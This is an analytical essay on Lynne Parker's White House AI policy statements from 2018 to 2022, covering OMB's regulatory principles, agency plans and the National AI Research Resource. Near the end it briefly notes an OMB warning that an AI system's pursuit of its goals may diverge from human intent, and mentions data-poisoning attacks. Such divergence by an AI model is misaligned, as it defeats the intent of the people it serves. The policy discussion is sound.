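# Lynne Parker's interviews and speeches as a White House AI official, 2018–2022

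## Parker's White House posts and how journalists described them

Lynne Parker is an American computer scientist and roboticist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from August 2018 to August 2022, under Presidents Donald Trump and Joe Biden. OSTP is a small staff that advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across the federal government. In press calls, interviews and conference talks, Parker argued for trustworthy AI, opposed a single regulation for every use of it, and favoured partnership between government and companies. She also told audiences that the two parties largely agreed about AI. Because she spoke for both presidents, her statements are a fair test of whether the government's message on regulating AI changed with the president, but it is harder to tell from them what she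 herself thought.

### Three posts in four years

| Date | Post | President |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Assistant director for AI, OSTP | Trump |
| November 2019 | Deputy US chief technology officer | Trump, then Biden |
| January 2021 | Founding director, National AI Initiative Office | Trump, then Biden |
| August 2022 | Returns to the University of Tennessee | Biden |

Several sources give the starting date, including *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative*, a spring 2019 interview for the supercomputing conference SC19. SC19 described her in its programme as "the White House lead for AI policy" and credited her with helping to lead work on the executive order on AI that Trump signed in February 2019.

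Parker's second post was deputy US chief technology officer (CTO). Michael Kratsios, then the CTO, announced on Twitter that she and a colleague would be his deputies, according to FedScoop's *Winter Casey, Lynne Parker named deputy US CTOs*. FedScoop's article on her departure, *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker*, dates this to November 2019. She seems to have kept her old job as well, since Next TV's *CES 2020* gave her both titles two months later.

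OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* identified Parker, then still deputy CTO, as the founding director. Biden took office eight days later, but Reilly (2021) wrote in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation*, a conference report for Fortune, that she won the promotion under him. The Associated Press (AP) correctly placed her appointment in "the waning days of the Trump administration" in a June 2021 profile carried by the newspaper The Republic.

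Parker announced on LinkedIn one Monday in August 2022 that she was leaving that week. An OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that she had been on loan from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, for the whole four years and would be back in time for the new academic year. (She returned to OSTP for some months in 2025, under Trump.)

Parker researched teams of cooperating robots, the subject of her 1994 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2015 and 2016, under President Barack Obama, she worked at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Because of her NSF years, news outlets differed on how many administrations she had served. AP counted two, which is correct for her White House work. Federal News Network, in *Deputy US CTO Lynne Parker, top federal AI expert, leaving government*, counted three, which is correct for her government work as a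 whole and matches the count in her farewell message. The outlet also credited her with seven years of federal service, while Parker counted six, four at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and two at NSF.

During her two earlier years at NSF, Parker co-chaired the task force that produced the government's first strategic plan for AI research, published in 2016 under Obama. After joining OSTP under Trump in 2018, she oversaw the plan's revision.

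### What her office could do, and what it could not

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) describes an office with a small budget, $5 million in 2021, and few employees of its own. Its direct staff fell to the equivalent of 19 full-time people in 2018, the year Parker arrived. Borrowed staff did much of the work. In February 2020 OSTP had 4 political staff and 21 career staff, along with 34 people on assignment from other agencies and 4 on loan from universities and similar bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Parker must have been one of those four. Such a loan does not depend on a political appointment, which may help explain how she stayed on when the president changed.

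OSTP works mostly by persuasion. Each year it writes a memorandum on research priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House office that assembles the president's budget and issues binding guidance to federal agencies. OSTP then advises agencies as they draft their budget requests and helps OMB review them. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

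The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set up the American AI Initiative and shows how the work was divided. In this written instruction to executive branch agencies, Trump told those that pay for research to treat AI as a priority and to budget "an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate", without giving a figure. He also told them to open more government data to outside researchers, and told six departments and agencies to give AI projects a larger share of their supercomputers. Agencies that make education grants were to favour AI in their existing fellowship and training programmes. The order also called for a plan, which could be secret, to protect American AI technology from foreign rivals.

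Two of the assignments concerned rules for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and measurements, had 180 days to plan how the government would help write standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. OMB also had 180 days to send every agency a memorandum on regulating AI, after publishing a draft for comment. It had to coordinate with three officials, including the director of OSTP. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have another 180 days to tell OMB how they planned to comply.

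OMB, not Parker, controlled that timetable. In her slides for a June 2019 talk at NIST, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (Parker, 2019), Parker told her audience to expect the draft in or around June. The ten regulatory principles appeared in draft in January 2020, and OMB issued the final memorandum that November.

Congress put much of this on a firmer footing with the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The text now stands in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* subchapter and runs for ten years. It commits the president to four purposes: keeping the country's lead in AI research, leading the world in trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce, and making sure that civilian, military and intelligence agencies learn from one another's research. It also required OSTP to have an AI office, and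 gave the director of that office four duties:

- technical and administrative support for two committees, one of federal agencies and one of outside advisers
- acting as the point of contact on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities, states and others
- regular public outreach, with civil rights and disability rights organisations named in particular
- promoting the use of the Initiative's results across the government

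Parker's office had the duties of a secretariat, although the White House announced it as a "central hub" that would oversee and implement the national AI strategy. Congress made a committee of agencies responsible for the strategic plan for AI research and for proposing a coordinated research budget, and Parker's office supported that committee. The director of OSTP co-chairs it with a representative of the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, in rotation. The office could bring people together, draft documents, and keep agencies informed of one another's work. Parker could make substantial progress on some projects this way, as she did when she co-chaired the task force on a shared computing resource for researchers.

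Neither Trump's order nor the Act let Parker or her office write rules for private firms, license products, investigate anyone or impose fines. Those powers stayed with agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, each acting under its own laws. When Parker spoke about how the government should regulate AI, she was describing or recommending what others would do.

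### Czar, director, expert

The labels journalists gave her convey little of this. AP introduced her as "America's first AI czar". In Washington slang, a czar is an official responsible for one problem across many agencies, often with no legal power over any of them. The label is roughly accurate in that sense, but readers who don't know the idiom would picture someone giving orders. AP described the job itself more modestly, saying that Parker had once got robots to work together and now had to do the same for the government, along with companies, universities and allies. WNKY, a local broadcaster, ran a short version of the story on its site under the headline *Biden’s AI czar focuses on societal risks, preventing harm*, although the text dates her appointment to the last days of the Trump administration.

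The best description of the post in the AP profile came from Helen Greiner, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and had worked in the same MIT robotics laboratory as Parker. Parker could be doing research, Greiner said, "but instead she has chosen to try to herd a lot of cats together." Greiner, an old colleague, meant this as praise. Parker had tested her dissertation software on three of iRobot's early rovers, and Greiner called her "one of the pioneers" of multi-robot systems. Greiner was glad to have a robotics expert in such a senior White House role and hoped to see money go to cutting-edge research. AP did not mention her having any inside knowledge of OSTP. Still, her description is close to what Congress had asked for, and it conveys that the post lacked the authority "czar" implies.

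Fortune's "White House A.I. director" is closer to her real title but misleading in a different way. Parker directed an office within the chief technology officer's team at OSTP, where her superiors included, from June 2021, Biden's science adviser Eric Lander, a member of the Cabinet. There was little management between them, though, because Biden had still not nominated a chief technology officer by February 2023, so Parker was deputy to a vacant post for her whole time under him. That probably made her more visible than her place in the organisation chart would imply.

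The trade press, which writes for people who work in or sell to the government, was more exact. FedScoop's headline on her departure called her "White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director", which shortens her titles without inflating them much. Federal News Network's headline used "top federal AI expert", which describes her knowledge rather than her power and is defensible, since she has a doctorate in the field and more than 140 peer-reviewed papers. That headline still went a little further than the article, which opens by calling her "a top artificial intelligence expert".

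### Slides, press calls, stage remarks and interviews

Parker's public statements from these years survive in four forms, and they are not equally good evidence of what she thought.

Her slides are the most complete source and the least personal. *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (Parker, 2019), from 27 March 2019, is marked "Cleared for Public Use" on its first page and opens with quotations from Kratsios and Trump. The Kratsios quotation had already appeared in *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (Parker, 2018), a talk on cybersecurity from September 2018, about a month after she started the job. The March slides build up to seven "key messages", which the June 2019 slides for NIST repeat almost word for word. Both sets also mistakenly give two different messages the number seven, and number them correctly only on the summary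 page. These were stock slides, updated as events required, and they are excellent evidence of the official line in 2019. They show that Parker was willing to present it, but not whether she wrote it or would have put it differently in private.

In January 2020, Kratsios and Parker briefed journalists on the draft regulatory principles in a press call, and reporters handled her spoken words differently. VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation* attributed one explanation to them jointly, so it is unclear who gave it. MIT Technology Review paraphrased Parker as calling the principles intentionally broad. An AP report in Inquirer Technology, *White House proposes guidelines for regulating the use of AI*, quoted her directly as saying "These principles are intentionally high-level" and quoted Kratsios separately. Only the AP quotation is safe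 to use as Parker's own wording. Parker was also unlikely to criticise the policy on a call held to launch it, with her superior on the line.

Remarks on a conference stage are less scripted, and the questions are not always friendly or expected. Reilly's report from Fortune's AI conference in Boston in November 2021 is unusually valuable because it quotes Parker at length. But even quoted remarks can repeat official language. When asked about her office's goals, Parker named the first three purposes in the Act, in the same order. Her second, that the United States "leads the world in the development and use of trustworthy A.I.", is nearly verbatim from the statute. Reilly's own sentences between the quotations need more care. He reports Parker saying that a new advisory committee would "democratize access" to computing and data, but in her exit interview with Federal News Network she described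 the separate computing project that way. He may have combined two answers.

A sit-down interview gives an official the most room, and at the supercomputing conference SC19 in 2019 Parker used it both to outline policy and to speak candidly. The interviewer, Michela Taufer, was a professor in Parker's own department at the University of Tennessee and asked no awkward questions. When Taufer asked about the White House initiative, Parker went through the headings of the executive order: research, data and computing, standards, workforce, and international work. When Taufer asked what supercomputing had done for her research, Parker replied that robotics "hasn't primarily been a domain that lends itself to HPC" (high-performance computing), because robots in the field have to cope with limited bandwidth and noisy communications.

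Parker used her exit interview mainly to defend the work, though it ought to have been her most candid interview, since she had little to lose by then. She said agencies had "built up their capacity and prioritization of AI". She also saw good progress in all the priority areas of the research plans she had worked on since 2016, though she said a number of open areas remained for future work.

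## Trustworthy AI and the case against blanket regulation

Parker's argument about regulation started from the benefits of AI. At a National Academy of Public Administration event in April 2019, she said that "in some sense, it's unethical to not allow people to have access" to those benefits, according to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site. She presented this as the administration's view. She added that the government had to balance access against the cases where AI would hurt people, so it wanted a risk-based approach, in which oversight is stricter for uses that could do more harm.

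On this view, delay can also do harm. If a program finds tumours that radiologists miss and a rule keeps it out of hospitals for two years, some patients will die as a result. But the argument only works for AI that does what its makers claim, and in 2019 there was often no agreed way to check.

### Measuring trustworthiness

Parker conceded in October 2019 that the government, though it wanted trustworthy AI, had no way of knowing how to achieve it "because we don't know the standard ...". She wanted technical standards, meaning agreed specifications or tests, for measuring how accurate, robust and trustworthy a system is. According to Nextgov's *Building the Public's Trust in AI Is Key to Coming Guidance*, she also wanted tools for checking whether training data properly represent the people or cases a system will deal with.

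Facial recognition errors can be measured because each photograph has a right answer. NIST found in December 2019 that many systems falsely identified Asian or African people 10 to 100 times more often than white people, VentureBeat reported. The right answer for a loan application is much harder to determine, and NIST's own staff working on AI standards had pointed to the difficulty of measuring fairness or safety.

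Parker also argued, on bias, that AI should be judged against the decisions people already make, because "often, people are biased". She didn't want to hold AI to "an unreasonable level of perfection" when "we know" it can do better than people do. The comparison seems right to me in principle, but "we know" is too strong. If nobody had a standard for trustworthiness, nobody could know in general that AI systems were less biased than the people they replaced. A company can also apply one biased program to all its applicants, whereas a prejudiced loan officer sees only some of them.

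### Rules from each sector's agency

Parker said on the January 2020 press call about the draft regulatory principles, "We purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations," according to the AP report carried by the news site TribLIVE. Each agency would write whatever rules its sector needed.

She explained this at greater length on 10 January, at a public event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), she says that driverless cars raise very different regulatory problems from medical devices, and that the hard part had been writing guidance that would also work for drones and mortgage loans. She concludes that "not all AI needs to have a regulation about it", though some uses do.

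She also explained why an administration that was "not big on adding new regulations" was issuing regulatory principles. She said that without a common approach, states and cities would each write their own rules, and companies would have to do something different in every place. She therefore called the principles "pro-innovation".

Others in the administration used harsher language that week. In a written statement, OSTP urged Europe and other allies to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models", and AP attributed the phrase "innovation-killing" to Kratsios. On the press call, an administration official whom VentureBeat did not name described local bans on facial recognition as overregulation. The official complained that civil servants in San Francisco, which had passed the first such ban in May 2019, might break the law by unlocking their government phones. Parker's remarks at CNAS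 about a patchwork of local rules were milder, and she didn't mention facial recognition.

She also differed a little from Kratsios on Europe. He had encouraged the European Union to use the American principles as a framework. When the CNAS moderator asked about diverging national rules, Parker said it wasn't realistic to expect one regulatory approach to work everywhere, because countries differ on questions like how much privacy is enough. She thought governments could agree on high-level principles, as members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had done in 2019, and each nation should then regulate in its own way.

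### How the principles were meant to work

Parker had outlined the procedure in October 2019: a draft memo, public comment, a final memo, and then a plan from each agency for its own field. The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), came out on 7 January 2020 under the name of Russell Vought, OMB's acting director. It asked agencies to consider ten principles when they dealt with AI in the private sector. It did not cover the government's own use of AI, including use by the police.

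1. Public trust in AI
2. Public participation in making rules
3. Scientific integrity and good information
4. Risk assessment and management
5. Benefits and costs
6. Flexibility, with a preference for rules about results over rules about design
7. Fairness and non-discrimination
8. Disclosure and transparency
9. Safety and security
10. Coordination between agencies

OMB took comments for 60 days, the figure Parker gave at CNAS, although AP reported a month. The final memo, issued on 17 November 2020, gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit plans covering their legal powers over AI, the information they already collected about it, the uses of AI within their remit, the existing rules that held AI back, and any new rules they were considering.

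Suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then wanted a new rule for software that reads medical scans. It would first have to identify the problem and consider whether existing law, voluntary standards or a pilot programme could deal with it. If not, it would compare the costs and benefits of the possible rules, in money where it could, and compare the software's mistakes with those of doctors working without it. Vought added in the final memo that if an AI application lowers the overall risk, regulations "presumably should permit" it. This turns Parker's comparison of AI with biased human decisions into an instruction to regulators. Both versions also warn against an "impossibly high standard", close to her "unreasonable level of perfection", although nothing shows who first drafted the idea.

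If the FDA's proposed rule counted as significant, it would first go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' rules, and OIRA would let other affected agencies comment. The FDA would then publish the proposal for public comment. The Department of Transportation would follow the same steps for drones, but it would consider the risk of crashes instead of missed diagnoses. It might, for example, require drones to meet a certain safety record in flight and let manufacturers decide how to design the software.

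Parker told the CNAS audience that this was the first regulatory process for AI in the world that "actually has teeth", because any agency's AI rule would have to get through OIRA. MIT Technology Review had reported that agencies would justify their rules to OSTP, which could not block them. Parker's account is better supported, since the final memo also assigns the review to OIRA. In the same answer she called the approach "light touch", which is compatible with her first description because the review applied to agencies. They faced review for proposing a strict rule but not for ignoring a dangerous product. The principles placed no duty directly on companies.

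The final memo was somewhat friendlier to regulation than the draft. Vought now wrote that narrowly tailored rules could help American companies compete, and that rules that reduce accidents can build public trust and so help an industry grow. He also addressed the memo to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. In January, a White House official had told Next TV only that such agencies would probably follow the principles voluntarily.

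### The critics and the defence

AP's reporter thought the draft was too vague to satisfy people worried about accountability when computers help decide who gets a mortgage or a job. Parker replied, in effect, that agencies would supply the detail, which is a reasonable answer as long as they do.

Knight (2020) raised a different worry in the WIRED story *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, that the principles "might deter regulation of AI" just when many people thought it was needed. Some admirers read the principles in much the same way. The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* praised OSTP and OMB for sticking with "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting companies release new technology without first asking the government.

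*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings after the final memo, gave the fullest version of Knight's worry. It agreed with Parker that rules should differ by sector and risk, but objected that the ten principles worked as a checklist agencies had to complete before acting, with no matching pressure to act where AI was already doing harm. It listed several areas that needed tougher rules or enforcement, including hiring software, medical devices that change as they take in new data, and driverless cars. It also doubted that OIRA's small staff knew enough about AI to review such rules well.

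I think this is the strongest criticism, and Parker's objection to blanket regulation doesn't answer it. A government can reject a single law for all AI and still tell the FDA and the Labor Department to write demanding rules by a fixed date. OMB asked agencies to think harder before regulating than before deciding not to.

The draft memo's defenders also made valid points. An earlier Brookings commentary, *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations*, noted that federal debate about AI had mostly been about jobs, productivity and weapons, and that the draft added public participation, discrimination and transparency. It explained that a hiring program can discriminate without any data on race, for instance by using postal codes as a proxy, and that the draft told agencies to consider whether their actions would increase or reduce unlawful discrimination.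 It conceded that the memo did not have the force of regulation or law. R. David Edelman, who directed a technology policy project at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that the White House was building a "regulatory sieve", which he thought was a reasonable form of quality control. He was also glad that it named trustworthy AI as a goal.

### Did the agencies write their plans?

Parker said at CNAS that agencies would use their plans to "dig into the use cases" that mattered most in their fields, but most agencies seem never to have done so.

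| Step | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Draft memo | Early summer 2019, by Parker's estimate that April | 7 January 2020 |
| Final memo | August 2019, under the executive order | 17 November 2020 |
| Agency plans | 17 May 2021 | About 5 of 41 agencies by November 2022 |

The final memo came 21 months after Trump's order and two weeks after he lost the election. The law firm Wiley observed in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that the timing pushed the planning into a new administration. Brookings hoped Biden's appointees would use the plans to produce a burst of sensible rules.

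Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for the plans in October and November 2022. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) reports that about 88 percent of the agencies that were probably required to produce a plan had not done so, which leaves about five plans from the 41 agencies examined. The researchers relied on public documents, so they could have missed a plan that an agency sent privately to OMB. But OMB had told agencies to post their plans online, so an unposted plan would also have violated its instructions.

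The Environmental Protection Agency, one of the few agencies to file a plan, reported that it had "no explicit statutory authority" to issue regulations on developing and using AI (EPA 2021). Pollution law would still apply to a factory that let software run its chimneys, but the EPA's report shows a limit of Parker's approach, because sector agencies can only do what Congress has given them the power to do. Other agencies may have filed nothing because they had nothing to report, and Lawrence and colleagues complained that the rules did not explain how to interpret a missing plan.

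They attributed the failure to vague instructions and to agencies' lack of staff, expertise and committed leaders. Parker judged agencies' capacity more positively in her exit interview that August, but she may have been talking about a different kind of capacity, since an agency can get better at funding or using AI without getting better at regulating it.

Most of this is hard to blame on Parker, because the plans were due at OIRA and her office had no power to demand them. But as director of the National AI Initiative Office, she was the government's point of contact on AI throughout the period, and the missing plans weaken her 2020 case for leaving the details to agencies.

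Agencies did much better with a later requirement to post plans for their own use of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 19 of the 24 largest had done so on time by January 2025. So the government could get agencies to write plans about AI, though these plans did not cover how agencies regulated companies.

The 2020 memo is probably still formally in force. Lawrence and colleagues treated it as binding in late 2022, and no title in the White House list of OMB memos from January 2025 to June 2026 mentions its withdrawal. The AI memos that OMB replaced in 2025 covered agencies' own use and purchase of AI, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. I have found no sign that anyone still collects the plans.

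### Explainability and the comparison with medicines

Parker discussed trust again in November 2021, at Fortune's conference in Boston. "How do you trust a system if you don't know how it's making decisions", she asked, according to Reilly's report. If a system reached its decision by "some crazy reasoning", she wanted to know. But she didn't think every system needed a full explanation. She said doctors use some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because experience shows that they are effective. She thought AI could have similar latitude where nobody's life or civil rights were at stake.

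Here she applies her risk-based approach to explanations. The comparison with medicines is good, but it supports a stronger case for regulation than she drew from it. We know that a new drug works because its maker has to run clinical trials and show the results to the FDA before selling it. Most AI products face no such test. If testing is to replace understanding, somebody has to require the tests, perhaps even for fairly harmless products.

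Parker also said that many applications involved a trade-off between a highly accurate system that people don't fully understand and a more understandable one that performs less well. She hoped research would remove this trade-off. At CNAS in 2020 she had given security as another reason to work on explainability, saying that researchers who understand how a system learns can see where it is vulnerable.

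Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary on the same CNAS panel, thought engineers could already avoid some of the trade-off. He described a Navy ship that steered itself by hand-written if-then rules, which people can read and check, and used machine learning only to recognise what was in its camera images. This approach works for navigation because people had already written down the rules, but it helps less with medical scans because nobody can fully describe a tumour in writing.

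### The harms she named

Parker named several harms in these remarks. In 2019 she talked about biased decisions and unrepresentative training data. At CNAS she discussed attacks that fool AI systems or poison their training data, and said there was no immediate answer to them. She also accepted that some occupations would disappear. She proposed retraining as the remedy, citing a pledge by more than 350 companies to provide over 14 million training opportunities. In 2021 she added political repression, violations of privacy and civil rights, and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

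Parker did not discuss people losing control of an advanced AI system in any of these interviews or talks. The draft memo she helped launch explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, including systems able to improve their own general abilities, which it called "more theoretical". Vought dropped that sentence from the final version but kept the focus on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. In an appendix to both versions, OMB warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". Researchers call this the alignment problem, but Parker is not on record as discussing that passage.

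No interviewer seems to have asked her about the risk, and her silence doesn't show that she thought it was unreal. At CNAS she did talk about AI going beyond the narrow pattern recognition of the day. She said that a small child who has seen a fish twice in a picture book can recognise a real one at the aquarium, and that the government was funding research into machines that could learn from so few examples. She expected breakthroughs but couldn't say when. They interested her because China's advantage in data might disappear "almost overnight".

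## Government research, private companies and shared computing

Parker's hopes for machines that learn from few examples depended on federal research money, which she saw as the government's main contribution to AI. In her account, the government pays for long-term basic research and companies turn the results into products. Universities do much of the research and train people for the field, so they need data and computing power. University access to computing, which took up a few lines on her 2019 slides, later became the subject of a national plan priced at $2.6 billion.

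### Who pays for what

Parker's slides for the National Academy of Public Administration in April 2019 and for NIST that June both include the statement that the federal government "serves a critical role in supporting long-term fundamental R&D". The usual argument is that basic research takes years to pay off and competitors can use the results, so a company can't count on earning its money back. The slides don't make this argument explicitly. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the government's later research plan, comes closer when it calls for public investment in "challenges that other sectors will not address on their own".

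Parker's 2019 NIST slides also included a page, missing from the April set, on what each partner contributes. The government offers new funding, federal data and computing time. Universities also invest, and they educate the workforce. Parker was asking companies for more than products, since they were to match the agencies' investments and, apparently, open up some of their own data and infrastructure.

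At Fortune's conference in November 2021, Parker said of recent AI innovations that "many of them are due to decades of investments by the federal government". The neat split between public research and private products comes from Reilly's paraphrase of her remarks, though it roughly fits the slides. The split was already a little out of date, because the largest private firms were doing frontier research as well as building products. Six months later, her own task force reported that some kinds of AI research needed so much data and computing that only those firms could take part.

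### Research plans and training

The slides describe three layers of coordination for federal AI research. A select committee of the most senior research officials advised the White House on priorities, a subcommittee of officials with budget authority carried them out, and a working group connected the specialists. The national research plan gave the agencies a common list of priorities, but each agency still spent its own budget.

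By the time Parker left in August 2022, the plan had eight priorities. Federal News Network's article on her exit interview lists seven of them, including long-term research, safety, shared data and standards. It omits the expansion of partnerships between government and companies, which was one of her main themes. The outlet expected the next update by the end of 2022, but it came out in 2023.

In her 2019 slides, Parker wrote that the country "urgently needs workers who are skilled in STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). She cited Trump's 2017 request that the Education Department devote $200 million to teaching those subjects and computer science, and industry's promise of a further $300 million. She also acknowledged that AI might eliminate jobs or leave workers with the wrong skills, and pointed to NSF research on how people and machines could work together.

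In the exit interview she talked more about specialists. "The key determinant to global competitiveness comes back to our people," she said. She described efforts to create a civil service job category for AI work and to bring in experts temporarily from companies and universities. She also praised the National AI Research Institutes, university-based centres that had received $360 million by then and reached 40 states. NSF funded them with other agencies and with Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture, so companies were helping to pay for research that Parker usually described as the government's job.

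### The resource divide

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was the most ambitious attempt to give universities the computing and data Parker said they needed. In *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a White House post under her own name, Parker (2022) argued that large technology companies and rich universities had most of these resources. She wrote that this narrowed the range of ideas in AI and could lead to biased systems, and that "it matters who is doing the AI research and development."

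In 2019 Parker presented access to data and supercomputers mainly as a way to keep America ahead. By 2022 she also presented it as a matter of fairness. It is unclear how much of the new wording was hers, because parts of the post and of her exit interview match the task force's interim report almost word for word. When she told Federal News Network that the routes into AI research were "too often accessible only by a limited few", she was repeating, with small changes, a letter at the front of that report, signed by the heads of NSF and OSTP.

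The NAIRR Task Force (2022) supported the case with figures on who entered the field. Among U.S. residents who earned AI doctorates in 2020, about 7 percent were Hispanic and 2 percent Black. Women earned about a fifth of new AI doctorates in North America. These figures don't show that a shortage of computing caused the disparities, and free computer time would not remove the other obstacles to getting a doctorate.

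### Twelve members, and a confusion in Fortune

Congress ordered the task force in the National AI Initiative Act, and it launched on 10 June 2021 with Parker and an NSF official as co-chairs. Its 12 members were drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. The members from private organisations included Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, which sells the kind of computing the task force was considering.

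The advisory committee that Reilly described as still being formed in November 2021 was the separate panel of outside advisers that the same Act required. It can't have been this task force, which had held its first meeting in July, according to the White House. His quotation about democratising access fits the task force better, so he probably combined two of Parker's answers, though she may have combined them herself on stage.

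### The design and its price

The task force published its interim report in May 2022 and its final report on 24 January 2023, which the White House announced that day in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). Parker left five months before the final report and one of her staff replaced her as co-chair, so she may not have agreed with every detail of it.

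Under the plan, a researcher at a small college would sign in to a single website and apply for computing time. If reviewers approved the project, it might run on a university supercomputer, at a national laboratory or on a commercial cloud (computers rented from a company over the internet). Research using legally protected data would take place in a secure zone, and ordinary research in an open one. The data would be stored close to the computers because a terabyte takes many hours to cross the ordinary internet, while a computing cluster can read it from its own storage in seconds.

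Students, non-profits, government researchers and small firms with certain federal grants could also use the resource. The interim report would have given larger companies limited access for research in the public interest if they published the results.

A majority of the task force wanted NSF to house the project. A committee of agencies would set its direction, and an independent organisation outside government would run it day to day. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so that the equipment stayed current. Running the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million.

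### Would it help the companies it was meant to balance?

The task force invited public comments in 2021, and some civil-society groups objected to the whole idea. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of technology, argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could supply computing on the necessary scale. The government would have to rent it from them, they said, so a program meant to open up the field would strengthen those companies. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the likely result "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

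The groups also objected that cloud companies supply researchers' software and tools as well as computing power, and so influence what researchers study and how. They worried that giving researchers access to government data could compromise privacy, and that companies could put models built with public resources to other uses. They wanted the project paused and the money spent on scholarships, on researchers who study AI's social effects, and on giving affected communities a say. They also wanted companies to stop co-funding the AI institutes that Parker later praised.

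The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021) took a less sweeping position. It wanted partnerships with companies to play an "extremely limited role", with strict limits on the companies' influence and access to government data. But civil society groups were divided, and Consumer Reports (2021) applauded the plan for a shared resource.

Parker and AI Now both thought that a few companies held the computing and data that much of AI research had come to depend on. Parker wanted to give more people access to that kind of research, but AI Now doubted that the country should pay for more of it.

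Parker replied in a FedScoop interview that companies would be "purely providing a computational service". This is a good answer to the worry about researchers' data, because a company that only rents out machines has no claim on the work people do with them. The interim report also recommended standard agreements under which users would keep their intellectual property. The contracts would still have to stop cloud companies from looking at the data they stored.

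Her answer about influence is only partly convincing. A company can supply computing without having a vote on which projects go ahead, but the task force didn't limit companies "purely" to that role. Google Cloud's vice president helped to design the system. Under the final report, industry experts could sit on technical advisory boards and companies could contribute to running costs, although advocacy groups could also have seats on advisory boards. The interim report suggested that companies could supply their own data and "glean insights" from the resulting research.

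The reply doesn't answer the objection about money, because a company that provides a service expects to be paid for it. It also doesn't address dependence on a single company. The interim report itself warned that moving large datasets can be expensive on commercial clouds, so a project that starts on one company's machines may be hard to move elsewhere.

AI Now overstated its case in one respect. The task force planned to use university and government machines for the largest single jobs and commercial clouds for work that could be spread out, so cloud companies would have received only part of the $2.25 billion. But public machines also depend on industry. Summit, the government supercomputer in Parker's 2019 slides, contained more than 27,000 Nvidia chips.

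### From pilot to operations centre

The final report included a pilot as a way to start early, and NSF launched one in January 2024. According to Government Executive (2026), its partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it was due to expire in January 2026. The pilot continued past that date, and by September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF.

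That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre to run the website, coordinate suppliers and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego center, put the award at $35 million over five years. Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, the head of the Texas center, had both served on the task force. The choice is not surprising, because few organisations have comparable experience. It put universities rather than a cloud company in charge of coordination.

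| | Task force plan, January 2023 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system | $55–65 million a year | About $7 million a year |
| Computing, data and other resources | $2.25 billion over six years | Not covered by the operations award |
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | A bill reintroduced in the Senate |

GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, confirms that the award pays for coordination, not research or new equipment. Government Executive wrote that the project was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, while MeriTalk said the pilot still lacked permanent status and that senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to establish it in law. Both can be right, since NSF can commit to a programme that Congress has not yet made permanent.

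The operations award is far too small to be the subsidy Whittaker feared, but companies could still influence the research. The new centre will coordinate models and tools as well as computing, and OpenAI, one of the pilot's partners, is known for its models. A researcher who builds a project around a company's model depends on that company more than one who rents its computers, and Parker's phrase "computational service" doesn't cover that greater dependence.

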